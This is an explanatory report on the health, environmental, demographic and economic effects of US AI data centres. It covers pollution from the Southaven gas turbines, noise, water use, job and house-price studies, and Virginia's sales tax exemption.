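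Poorer places don't always suffer most, though. Virginia's data centres keep large numbers of diesel generators, which run mainly for tests. Han and colleagues estimate that if these generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow, they cause 13 to 19 deaths and $220 million to $300 million in health costs a year. In 2023 they emitted about 7% of the permitted amount. Fairfax City, where household incomes are 71% above the national level, is the worst affected, at about $100 per household. The city of Falls Church and Montgomery County, Maryland, two more well-off suburbs of Washington, come next. Loudoun County, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, comes tenth at $30, behind three counties in Maryland. A long power cut would raise these figures a great deal, and if the generators emitted everything their permits allow, the health costs would be $2.2 billion to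 $3.0 billion.

### Moving the computing

The harm to health from training a model depends on where it is trained, and a model can be trained in Oregon as easily as in Iowa. Han and colleagues calculate that a training run the size of the one for Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, would cause $230,000 of harm to health if it took place in Oregon and $2.5 million if it took place in Iowa. The electricity would cost a little over $2 million in either state.

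Researchers simulated a network of data centres that could send work to one another and initially had $393 million in health costs. A program assigned each hour's work to the sites with the lowest combined cost of electricity, carbon dioxide and harm to health. Health costs fell by about a quarter in the main case. The saving depends on spare capacity. The largest possible reduction was 12% if each site could take on 20% more than its usual work, and 44% if each could take on twice its usual work.

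When the program considered only carbon dioxide, emissions fell but health costs rose by 3% to 4%. This can happen because a tonne of soot does much more harm when it is released upwind of a city, while the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't depend on where it is released. Companies that advertise low-carbon computing may therefore be moving pollution towards more people. When the program considered both health costs and carbon dioxide, with enough spare capacity and a carbon price of $200 a tonne, it cut health costs by 33%, carbon dioxide by 7% and spending on electricity by 4%.

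Few companies could achieve the larger reductions now. AI chips are scarce and expensive, so hardly any company leaves half of them idle so that it can shift work to states with cleaner air. Many users also need quick answers, which limits how far away their requests can be processed. Moving work to another site also slightly increases the pollution that people near that site breathe. Total harm falls, but some people are worse off, and the first version of the paper warned that minimising total harm could worsen existing inequalities.

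### Gas turbines in Southaven

The national studies attribute a share of the grid's pollution to data centres, but in Southaven, Mississippi, researchers could observe a single AI data centre's pollution directly. Gas turbines there supply Colossus 2, a data centre owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and by July 2026 the site had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, more than any American nuclear reactor. Mississippi treated the turbines as mobile equipment, which exempted them from the permits a power plant needs.

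The company does not publish hourly emissions, and the nearest official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 km away, so Qiang, Huang and colleagues used satellite data in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. Nitrogen dioxide absorbs particular colours of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can measure how much of the gas lies between the ground and the upper atmosphere. TEMPO, a satellite instrument, does this over North America every daylight hour.

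The researchers took the average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the average for similar land 10 to 20 km away. They compared this difference in 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025, which removes the effects of the seasons and most existing traffic. From April to July, the difference rose by an amount equal to 49% of the nitrogen dioxide previously above the site. In August and September, the rise was more than twice as large.

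Several checks point to the turbines:

- A second satellite showed that the increase was the most unusual at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020.
- The excess grew as more turbines arrived, stretched downwind and was largest when weak winds let the gas build up.
- Two other power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it.
- The same method found no increase at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana, which makes building work an unlikely cause.

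Satellites measure all the gas above a place, not just the gas at street level. Their measurements are strong evidence of where the air got worse and why, but they don't show how much more nitrogen dioxide people inhaled or whether anyone fell ill.

### Who breathes it and who dies

About 116,000 people, including around 30,000 children, live in the hotspot, the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Two-thirds of the residents live across the state line in Tennessee, mainly in southern Memphis. Qiang and colleagues found that 76% of the hotspot's residents are Black and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 52% and 18% in Shelby County, which contains Memphis, and 33% and 10% in DeSoto County, which contains Southaven.

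Most of the deaths from the turbines' pollution occur outside Memphis. Qiang and colleagues estimated the turbines' emissions from operating records and used InMAP, an air pollution model, to follow the particles that form from nitrogen oxides. They found about 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Half of these deaths occur more than about 150 km away, because the particles take hours to form and the emissions have left Memphis by then.

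| Where people die | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Mississippi, which authorised the turbines | 18% |
| Tennessee | 35% |
| Other states | 47% |

The people in the hotspot still face the greater risk. About two deaths a year, half the total, occur more than 150 km away, among some 300 million people, for an average risk of less than 1 in 100 million. If 3 million people live closer than that, their average risk is about 1 in 1.4 million, or roughly 100 times higher. The estimate also excludes the direct effects of breathing nitrogen dioxide, including childhood asthma, and the effects of ozone and the particles that turbines emit directly. The hotspot's residents probably bear a large part of this uncounted harm. Counting only deaths would therefore understate how much southern Memphis is affected, although a study limited to the hotspot would miss most of the deaths.

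The number of deaths is less certain than the share that occur outside Mississippi. The estimate with AP4 is 6.0 deaths, about 97% of them outside the state. Assuming a steeper link between PM2.5 and mortality nearly doubles the InMAP estimate, to 8.5.

Per megawatt-hour, nitrogen oxides from the turbines do 3.6 times as much damage as those from grid power. When Qiang and colleagues also counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the total damage was about equal, because the grid still uses coal. Running Colossus 2 from the grid would therefore have caused roughly as many deaths in total, but people in southern Memphis would have breathed less of the pollution.

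Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, also use on-site gas turbines. *Data centers are hotbeds of health risks*, from EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington, cites a study prepared for a local campaign group that estimates the turbines' health damage at $53 million to $99 million a year. By mid-2026, developers had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas plants to supply American data centres directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier, though many will never be built. Qiang and colleagues estimate that each gigawatt of turbines without good pollution controls would cause 3.4 deaths a year if it ran near a city, as in Southaven.

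### Why the turbines lack better controls

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) passes exhaust and ammonia over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Of the 68 turbines delivered to Southaven, 14 have it. From April to July 2026, the rest produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to all the turbines would prevent about 88% of the deaths.

Whether SCR is worth its cost depends on how many years and whose deaths the analyst counts. Qiang and colleagues worked out the benefit of fitting it to a new turbine:

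| Years counted | Whose harm counts | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone's | $0.18 |
| 2 | Everyone's | $0.33–0.34 |
| 30 | Everyone's | $1.49–1.62 |
| 30 | Mississippi residents' only | $0.27–0.29 |

Most of the cost of SCR comes at the start, while the benefits build up each year the turbine runs, so it takes 9 to 10 years to pay for itself. Mississippi allowed most of the turbines to stay for about a year, and federal rules define "temporary" as up to two years, so SCR would not pay for itself during a turbine's stay. But the turbines keep running elsewhere after they leave. The firm that leases them out writes off their cost over 25 years, and one of its contracts with another data centre could last 18. If each state considers only the time a turbine spends there, each can reasonably decide against SCR, and the turbine may run for decades without it.

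The last row shows that even if Mississippi counted all 30 years, the benefits to its own residents would be worth less than 30 cents for every dollar spent on SCR. SCR would make sense only if the state's regulators also counted the benefits to people in Tennessee and beyond.

The 30-year result is fairly robust. It uses a discount rate of 7%, which gives little weight to later years. At 3%, the benefit rises to between $2.11 and $2.37. Some ammonia escapes from SCR equipment and also forms particles, but the benefit is still $1.20 to $1.47 at the ammonia levels allowed for the permanent power plant under construction on the same site. Adding SCR to a turbine already in use is harder to justify, since it costs more and takes 12 to 14 years to pay off. For the turbines now in Southaven, the benefit over their remaining time there would be less than 8% of the cost.

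Running the cleanest turbines first would prevent 20% to 34% of the deaths without new equipment, but Mississippi's order doesn't require it. The state's authorisation for all 14 turbines with SCR, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions, expires at the end of 2026, while many of the others may stay until dates between March and July 2027. As a result, the average turbine allowed to run in January 2027 will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity than the average turbine allowed to run in December 2026.

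A court may decide that the turbines needed full permits from the start. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over 27 of them in April 2026 under a law that lets citizens sue polluters when regulators don't (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). On 19 October, a federal judge refused the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case on constitutional grounds. She also rejected xAI's request to dismiss it, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

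The size of the emissions is also in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an alleged figure of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Qiang and colleagues estimate about 1,900 tonnes. The higher figure may describe what the turbines could emit at full power, the amount permits usually limit, and the lower one reflects how much they actually ran.

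## Who lives near data centres, and what do they put up with?

Most people whose health suffers because of data centres' electricity use live near or downwind of power plants, often hundreds of kilometres from the data centres. People who live beside a data centre mainly put up with noise, exhaust from backup generators and competition for water. National figures mostly contradict campaigners' frequent claim that companies put data centres in poor communities. Their claim that companies put them in minority communities is better supported, though it applies more to data centres in and around cities than to the giant ones that companies are planning in the countryside.

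### Income and race near American data centres

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) covers 5,105 American data centre campuses, including ones that companies had announced by March 2026 but not yet opened. It matches each campus to its census tract, a small area that usually has about 4,000 residents, and compares those tracts with the rest of the country.

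| | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned for 2026–2030 | Tracts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Poverty rate | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| People per square kilometre | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
| Rural share | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |

All the figures describe the tracts in 2020, so differences between periods reflect where companies build, not changes in the neighbourhoods. Tracts with planned sites have a median income about 7% higher than other tracts ($91,608 against $85,678) and less poverty. Data centres that opened by 2023 are in tracts with a typical poverty rate but a clearly lower share of white residents.

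Data centres need a lot of power, fast internet connections and skilled staff, so cheap land isn't the only thing that determines where they are built. The researchers had expected lower incomes nearby because things that people don't want next door tend to end up where land is cheap. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* describes a study of 4,283 data centres in which local generating capacity was the best predictor of location. Developers also like the sites of closed coal plants because the power lines are still there.

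Companies are now building data centres further from cities, so the claim that data centres go to poor places may become more accurate than it has been so far. In the US, incomes rise from dense cities out through the suburbs, peak at around 500 people per square kilometre and fall again in the countryside. The sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 were near that peak, and many of the planned ones are further out. By 2029, the expected sites are in tracts no richer than the rest. Houston Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* reports that large data centres due in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city's centre, 26% further than those of 2026, and that the new locations tend to be poorer than the previous ones.

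Median income also varies widely among tracts with planned sites. The standard deviation is almost $39,000, so many of these tracts must have median incomes well below the national average.

### Small governments and large companies

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues worry that rural governments will get bad terms when they negotiate with data centre companies. A small county may have no planner or lawyer who has dealt with a big industrial project, while the company has plenty. This is plausible, but the researchers did not compare any agreements.

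ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) cites figures on public hearings from Zoned Out, a tool Harvard researchers built to track data centre decisions. Communities that had a hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, and those without one were roughly 60% people of colour. Local opposition or officials blocked 66% of the projects that had a hearing, while 80% of those without one won approval. Hearings may be more common where opponents have already organised, so they probably explain only part of that difference, but residents can't oppose a project they don't know about. In Augusta, Georgia, officials first authorised a 200-acre data centre in 2022 without a hearing, and a woman who had just bought a house ten minutes' walk away found out afterwards.

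When one community refuses a project, developers can also move it to a place where people have less power to refuse. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026), developers proposed a huge complex in Colleton County, South Carolina, after failing to build a similar one in a whiter and richer area. In Colleton County, 23% of residents are poor and 41% are Black or Latino. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and national averages wouldn't show it either.

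### Why other studies find disadvantage

The best evidence of a racial disparity comes from the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers 5,291 data centres and 81,000 census tracts. Gault (2026), in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*, reports that the odds of hosting a data centre are 2.2 times as high in majority-Black neighbourhoods as in white neighbourhoods in the same state, 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic ones and 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian ones. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so if 2% of white neighbourhoods had a data centre, 2.2 times the odds would mean that about 4.3% of majority-Black neighbourhoods did.

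The disparities remained when the researchers accounted for income, education, land costs, distance from major power lines and other factors. Dhanaraj Thakur, one of the researchers, told Gault that he doubted developers were deliberately choosing communities of colour. He and his co-author partly blamed redlining, the practice of denying loans to people of colour outside certain neighbourhoods. Utilities often ran power lines through those neighbourhoods, and developers build data centres near the lines. But this can't fully explain the disparities, since they remained after the researchers accounted for distance from the lines.

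These results conflict with the national averages less than they seem to, partly because the comparison group differs. Suppose a country has two states of equal population, one 80% white and the other 40%. The whiter state has 90% of the data centres, in tracts that are 65% white, and the other state has the rest, in tracts that are 30% white. The average data centre tract is then 61.5% white, slightly above the national 60%, even though the tracts with data centres in each state are less white than the state itself. A national comparison is better for describing who lives near data centres, while comparing tracts within a state is better for studying how companies choose sites, at least where they have already settled on a state.

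The choice of facilities matters at least as much. Gault writes that hyperscale data centres, the very large ones built by companies such as Meta and Google, are mostly in white rural communities. The racial disparity therefore probably comes mainly from smaller buildings in and around cities, many of them rented out to several companies. Since new AI sites are mostly very large, the disparity for AI is likely smaller than for data centres in general, despite prominent exceptions such as Southaven.

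Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, studied 550 data centres that environmental agencies regulate, just under a tenth of the American total. About 4 million people live within a mile of them. These residents are disproportionately people of colour and breathe air dirtier than the national median, but they are not unusually poor. The pollution figures cover all sources, including traffic and factories, so they show that many data centres are in places with bad air but not that the data centres caused it.

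Drawing circles around data centres also tends to give cities more weight. A one-mile circle covers about 8 square kilometres, which would hold about 24,000 people in a city with 3,000 per square kilometre and about 80 in farmland with 10. An average over residents, which describes the people who live near data centres, counts the city site 300 times as heavily as the rural one. An average over tracts, which describes the places companies pick, counts the two sites equally.

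Comparisons of larger areas can support very different conclusions about who lives near data centres. The *2026 Data Center Impact Report* (2026) puts median household income at about $89,000 in counties with ten or more data centres and $64,000 in counties with none. But counties without data centres are largely rural, so this mostly compares cities with the countryside. NYU Tandon reports that 97.5% of data centres are in metropolitan or smaller urban areas. These areas consist of whole counties and contain a good deal of farmland, so the figure is compatible with a move to rural tracts. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of Americans live within 5 miles of an operating data centre, but few of them can hear it.

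Even a census tract can be too large to show who lives beside a data centre. In an area with 10 people per square kilometre, a tract of 4,000 people is about 20 km across, and its median income may not describe the dozen households next to the site.

Santangelo concluded from ZIP code data that environmental burdens fall disproportionately on lower-income communities while richer ones get the productivity gains, but his abstract gives no figures. He measured the burden by combining the density of data centres with an index of environmental vulnerability. Many such indices include poverty, and if his does, lower-income areas would score as more burdened partly because they are poor.

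Advocacy groups often give no baseline for comparison. The Kapor Foundation's *New Report Reveals How California's Growing AI Infrastructure Threatens Environmental and Health Equity* (2025) puts 82% of the state's operating and planned data centres in communities with poor air and 79% in those with the highest exposure to hazardous waste. If 75% of Californians live with poor air, 82% is only slightly more than expected. Marrinan (2025), in *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities*, gives a more useful figure from an earlier stage of the foundation's work. Nearly a third of California's data centres are in the tenth of areas with the most diesel pollution, around three times the share expected by chance. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) sees a "very strong correlation" with social vulnerability in a study that found nearly half of data centres in tracts above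 the national median for vulnerability. Half of all tracts are above the median, so random placement would produce roughly the same result.

Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers Are Located in Environmental Justice Areas* describes a study of 81 data centres by the non-profit Front and Centered. The study found that over half were in the census tracts with the highest shares of people of colour. Many are in the centre and east of the state, where dams provide cheap electricity. In Grant County, 45% of residents are Hispanic and data centres use 37% of the energy.

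None of these studies traces pollution from data centres' electricity to the people who breathe it, and Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. The studies show who lives nearby, which matters most for noise, generators and water.

### Would cleaner locations help?

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also asked whether pollution is growing because data centres use more electricity or because companies are building them on dirtier grids. They split the growth into two parts:

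change in pollution = average intensity × change in electricity use + average electricity use × change in intensity

Intensity is the pollution per megawatt-hour across all data centre locations. Average intensity and average electricity use are each the midpoint between the first and last years' values. For example, if electricity use rises from 100 million to 300 million megawatt-hours and new sites on dirtier grids raise intensity from 0.50 to 0.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, emissions grow by 115 million tonnes. Higher electricity use accounts for 105 million tonnes of that growth, and the change in location accounts for 10 million.

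In the announced plans for 2024 to 2030, electricity use accounts for about 97% of the growth in both carbon dioxide and damage from local air pollution, and where data centres are built accounts for about 3%. Between 2010 and 2025, a shift to cleaner places reduced carbon dioxide by 4% and air pollution damage by 12%, compared with what the 2010 pattern of locations would have produced. The projection assumes that companies build everything they have announced, which would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, more than three times the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory's central estimate. The 97% share would change little if they built only part of it in the same places.

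Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to steer data centres elsewhere would do little to reduce total pollution. But the 3% measures how much companies' own plans change the mix of locations, not how much a government could change it, so it doesn't establish this. In the same data, an extra megawatt-hour causes $3.76 of local air pollution damage in the cleanest of 13 grid regions and $17.06 in the dirtiest, so moving a data centre from the dirtiest to the cleanest would cut that damage by 78%. Carbon dioxide emissions vary less, from 0.41 to 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour, so the same move would cut them by 39%. Data centres' electricity use will likely more than triple between 2024 and 2030, so better locations can't stop their carbon emissions from rising, but they could prevent a substantial share of the deaths from data centres' air pollution.

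### Noise

Noise fades with distance, so almost everyone it affects is nearby. Cooling fans run day and night, transformers hum, and some sites have gas turbines or test diesel generators. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, gathered the public measurements they could find for named large data centres. Individual readings ranged from 39 decibels to above 70, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. But the readings were taken at different distances and times, often with consumer meters, so they don't show how loud a typical data centre is. None came from a peer-reviewed study with properly calibrated instruments.

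At Great Oak, a housing development beside Amazon data centres in Prince William County, Virginia, noise readings reached 65 decibels at night. New fans, which residents think cost about $30 million, reduced the noise by around 10 decibels, but a low hum remained.

Local noise limits often miss this hum. They usually apply to A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. At 125 hertz, close to the pitch of an American transformer, A-weighting subtracts about 16 decibels, so a hum of 65 decibels counts as 49 and falls within a limit of 55. Low sounds also travel further and get through walls and round barriers more easily. In Sterling, Virginia, where residents complained of a hum and vibration, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 decibels at the edge of a residential property, within the limit of 55.

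The pitch of a fan is easy to predict:

pitch in hertz = number of blades × revolutions per minute ÷ 60

Consultants who analysed a broadcast recording from a data centre in North Dakota found a tone of 118 hertz, which a six-blade fan produces at 1,180 revolutions per minute. Planners could therefore ask for fan specifications before approving a site. Bray and Dominici expect the type of cooling to affect noise most, but nobody has checked by comparing data centres that are similar except for their cooling.

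The health effects of data centre noise are inferred from research on other kinds of noise. Research on roads, railways and aircraft links noise to annoyance, disturbed sleep and heart disease. Studies of low-pitched noise consistently find annoyance and, less consistently, poor sleep. Bray and Dominici searched through July 2026 and found no peer-reviewed study of data centre noise and health, and their October review presents harm to health as a hypothesis. The Network for Public Health Law goes much further, writing that data centre noise reaches 90 decibels and can cause hearing loss. Trade reports put the noise at 85 to 95 decibels inside air-cooled server halls, where it endangers technicians but not nearby residents.

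Most public measurements of data centre noise exist because somebody complained, so the record leaves out quiet data centres and noisy ones whose neighbours had no time to attend meetings or buy a meter. Several of the best-documented disputes are in prosperous northern Virginia, but that may be more because residents there can complain effectively than because they hear the most noise.

### When water use matters

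Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, and power plants evaporate more to supply their electricity. Next 10's *California data center emissions tripled from 2019 to 2023* estimates that the two uses together rose by 96% between 2019 and 2023, to 49.9 billion litres. That is only about 3.5 litres a day for each Californian, less than one toilet flush. The 116 billion litres that Next 10 considers possible by 2028 would be about 8 litres a day.

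Statewide averages hide how much a data centre's water use affects the people nearby. Other users lose almost nothing if water is plentiful and the data centre pays for its pipes and treatment, but if all the local water is already in use, every extra litre has to come from somebody else. Imperial County, in California's desert, depends entirely on water from the Colorado River, which is already subject to mandatory cuts, according to Santa Clara University. A developer wants to build a data centre of nearly a million square feet there. The county has approved it and the City of Imperial is suing, as Paudel reports in *The AI Data Center Boom, Redlining's Long Shadow, and the Urgent Fight*.

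Pumping groundwater for a data centre can lower the supply for distant communities that share the basin, and households with shallow wells are likely to notice first. Next 10's *Data Centers Expanding into Water-Stressed, Vulnerable Communities Across California* reports that many planned sites would import water from basins already under stress. Companies don't seem to avoid dry places much. NYU Tandon reports that local water shortages matter less than power when companies choose sites. Few environmental reviews are available for California's data centres, so it is hard to tell in advance how much water a particular site will take.

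Data centres can also cool their computers without evaporating water, but this usually takes more electricity and may need more fans. That could be worthwhile in Imperial County, but in a wet region that burns coal for electricity, it would save water that isn't scarce and add to the pollution that people downwind breathe.

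## Do the places that host data centres gain from them?

Companies promise jobs and tax revenue to the places that host data centres. The jobs come, but there are few for the money spent, probably 100 to 200 in a typical county. House prices rise a little, which helps owners and hurts renters. Property tax may be the largest gain. But many American states give up a lot of sales tax to attract data centres, and some of these tax breaks go to companies that would have come anyway.

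### Why the gains are hard to measure

Companies tend to build data centres in places that are already growing. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, studied counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, private employment grew by 13.6% in the future host counties and by 7.8% in counties that never got one. A standard comparison that ignored this difference suggested that data centres raise employment by 15%. When Bahar and Wright accounted for it, the estimate fell to between 4% and 5%.

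The power lines, fibre-optic cables and industrial land that attract data centres attract other employers too. Researchers therefore have to estimate how a county with a data centre would have done without one, and three studies from 2026 do this in different ways.

### Predicting data centres from old cables and old graduates

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, look for reasons to host data centres that have nothing to do with a county's recent growth. They use two: how close the county is to a junction of long-distance fibre cables, and how many of the country's urban graduates lived there in 1980. They multiply closeness to fibre by the growth of data centre revenue in China, and the share of graduates by its growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. Conditions in an Ohio county can't cause a boom in China, so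 the result predicts how much data centre business the county would attract from worldwide demand and old geography alone. They then estimate

change in outcome = β × predicted change in data centre revenue

where the change in revenue is in logarithms. For employment between 1995 and 2020, β is 0.039, so a county whose data centre revenue grew 2.7 times as much as another's (one unit on the log scale) gained about 3.9% more jobs. On an index that starts at 100 in 1995, its house prices rose by an extra 17.7 points. The average county's index reached 209.

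The method works only if fibre and graduates affect a county's economy solely through data centres. That is hard to believe of graduates, since cities that had many of them in 1980 have prospered for many other reasons. The share of graduates also accounts for most of the method's ability to predict which counties have data centres. When Alvarez and colleagues measure only whether a county ever had a data centre, they estimate that employment rises by nearly a fifth, even more than Bahar and Wright's uncorrected 15%. The method probably leaves much of the original problem unsolved.

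In a later revision, Alvarez and colleagues dropped the graduates from their analysis and used the terrain, which determines where long cables are cheap to lay, and the points where buildings can connect to those cables. They still found gains in employment, wages and house prices, and greater use of public water supplies.

Several results of the first version weaken when the researchers compare each county only with others in the same state. The effect on employment falls from 3.9% to 2.6% and could be due to chance, and the effect on construction jobs almost disappears. The effect on house prices is more robust, at 13.6 points.

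Total wages on the county's tax returns rose by 5.9% because more people were earning, not because they were paid more. The number of returns rose by about as much, so the average wage per return hardly changed.

### Synthetic counties and cancelled projects

For the May 2026 version of their study, Bahar and Wright built a synthetic comparison for each host county, a weighted mix of counties without large data centres:

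effect = growth in host county − Σ w × growth in comparison county

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that employment in the mix followed the same path as in the host county before the data centre opened. Suppose the mix is 50% county A, 30% county B and 20% county C, and employment in these counties grows by 10%, 5% and 0% after the opening. Employment in the host county would then have grown by 6.5% without a data centre. If it grew by 11%, the effect is 4.5 percentage points.

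This version covered about 770 data centres. Six years after the first one opened, the median host county had about 4,400 more private jobs than its synthetic twin, and wages were about 3% higher. House prices were 2% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The employment result was already uncertain, because when Bahar and Wright gave 300 counties without data centres invented opening dates, 63% of them showed an employment gap at least as large as the real average. Comparing an average with single counties is a harsh test, but it shows how much employment varies for reasons unrelated to data centres.

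In August Bahar and Wright (2026) replaced these findings with *New evidence on data center employment effects*. It covers about 1,500 data centres and compares the places that got one with places where companies announced a project and then cancelled it. Data processing jobs rise by 56% over the first decade and telecommunications jobs by 43%, which comes to 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county. The researchers now find no effect on wages and a 2% to 5% rise in house prices, and they no longer report a gain in total private employment.

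The new comparison is better because a company had judged both groups of places suitable. But it includes only 52 cancelled projects, and a town that stopped one may differ from a town that didn't. Some details have also changed between versions. In a May note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found similar gains in telecommunications jobs around hyperscale sites and around colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other companies. In August they found such gains only around hyperscale sites.

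Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, compares employment in Texas counties before and after data centres open and finds no significant net gain in information jobs. He suggests that new data centre jobs replace others in the same sector, and that some people may be doing much the same work under a new industry code.

### Before and after, in cities and elsewhere

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compare how employment and wages changed in counties after their first data centre opened with how they changed in similar counties that had none. Employment rises by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term, while wages rise by 5%. Nearly all of the gain is in metropolitan counties, where employment rises by 4.1%. Elsewhere, the effects on jobs and wages are negligible, though Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*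 mentions a small fall in unemployment. Rural counties probably gain little because they have few of the contractors and engineers that a data centre hires, so the money goes to firms from outside.

Alvarez and colleagues object that companies decide when and where to open a data centre based partly on how much they expect the area to grow. If metropolitan hosts were going to grow anyway, Yue and Zeng's method would attribute some of that growth to the data centre.

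The May version of Bahar and Wright's study found the opposite pattern, with a gain of 5.6% in the smaller half of host counties and 3.3% in the larger half. But many of those smaller counties had tens of thousands of jobs and could easily contain a city. Neither study provides much evidence that a remote county would gain thousands of jobs.

The table lists the main estimates. Those from Alvarez and colleagues are for each 2.7-fold increase in data centre revenue, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with those of the others.

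| | Alvarez and colleagues | Bahar and Wright, May | Bahar and Wright, August | Yue and Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +3.9% | +4–5% | 100–200 jobs | +3.5% |
| Wages | +5.9% in total, about 0 per tax return | +3% | no change | +5% |
| House prices | +17.7 index points | no clear change | +2–5% | – |
| Electricity prices | probably +0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour | – | – | +5% |

### What happens to electricity prices

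Yue and Zeng's 5% figure comes only from places where a utility's territory is small enough to isolate the effect, and they are less sure of it than of their other results.

Alvarez and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.009, which probably means a rise of 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 8% to 9% of the 2020 price, rather than a rise of 0.9%. On the same scale, the average county's electricity price rose by 0.038 between 1995 and 2020. American prices rose by more than half over that period, from about 7 cents to 10.6 cents, which is consistent with a rise of 3.8 cents but not 3.8%.

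The estimate falls almost to zero when the researchers compare counties within a state. The original result may therefore come from differences between states that are unrelated to data centres. But utilities often charge the same rates across many counties, so a comparison within a state would also miss a real increase that all of them share. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) instead estimates that doubling a state's data centre capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5%. The effect in any one place depends largely on how its utility divides costs among customers, which the next section explains.

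### Do these results apply to AI sites?

The data in Alvarez and colleagues' first version end in 2020, before the boom in generative AI. Bahar and Wright's data run to 2024, but only data centres that opened by about 2014 could have a full decade of results. Bahar and Wright describe a typical hyperscale campus as drawing 100 to 500 megawatts, while the turbines at Southaven alone can supply 1,800 megawatts.

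A site ten times as large needs far more builders and electricity, but probably not ten times as many permanent staff. Companies are also building new sites in more rural places, where Yue and Zeng find the smallest job gains. But a rural county has fewer people to share the tax revenue. Today's hosts may therefore gain fewer jobs than these studies suggest, but more tax revenue per resident.

### Owners, renters and builders

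If house prices rise by 2% to 5%, the owner of a $300,000 house gains $6,000 to $15,000. If rents rise by the same percentage, a tenant who pays $1,500 a month loses $360 to $900 a year, and according to Bahar and Wright's latest results, her wages don't rise to make up for it. Most of what tenants lose goes to landlords as higher rent. The homeowner has to sell or borrow to use her gain, and until then a higher valuation may just increase her property tax. Even if the average house price in a county rises, the houses closest to a data centre's cooling fans may lose value.

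Data centres create most of their jobs during construction. Hicks finds about 195 extra jobs in non-residential building for each data centre that opens in Texas. Meta's data centre in Sarpy County, Nebraska, employed more than 1,300 builders at its peak and created just over 300 permanent jobs, according to a magazine version of Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* reports that De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects 150 to 200 jobs from its data centres. Construction can last for years where companies keep adding buildings, but electricians in a county with a single site have to look for other work once it is finished. About half of the host counties in Bahar and Wright's May version had more than one large data centre.

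It is unclear how many of the permanent jobs go to existing residents. The matching rise in tax returns and total wages in Alvarez and colleagues' study suggests that workers moved in. In May, Bahar and Wright found no effect on population, which suggests that residents and commuters filled most of the jobs. Employment in a county can rise either way, but its unemployed residents benefit only if they get some of the jobs.

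### Property tax

A data centre's property tax can be worth more to its host community than its jobs. Suppose a company builds a $2 billion data centre in a county of 10,000 households that taxes property at 1% a year. The company would owe $20 million a year, or $2,000 per household, and its 150 employees would need few schools or roads. Bahar and Wright note that a single hyperscale campus can become one of a county's largest taxpayers.

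The county may keep much less than that. Some local governments cut the tax for years to win the project. Where the county taxes equipment, revenue falls as servers quickly lose value, unless the company keeps replacing them. Many states also give schools less aid as the local tax base grows. The remaining revenue can pay for better services, which also help tenants, or for lower tax rates, which mainly help property owners.

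### What Virginia gives up

Virginia has exempted data centres from sales tax on their computers and software since 2008, as long as they invest $150 million and create 50 jobs. When the state renewed the exemption in 2016, officials expected it to cost $56.6 million in the 2021 budget year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group in the state. In the 2025 budget year it cost about $1.9 billion, about 34 times the 2021 forecast. The cost rises automatically because the exemption has no cap and companies keep buying servers. Five companies have received 82% of the benefit.

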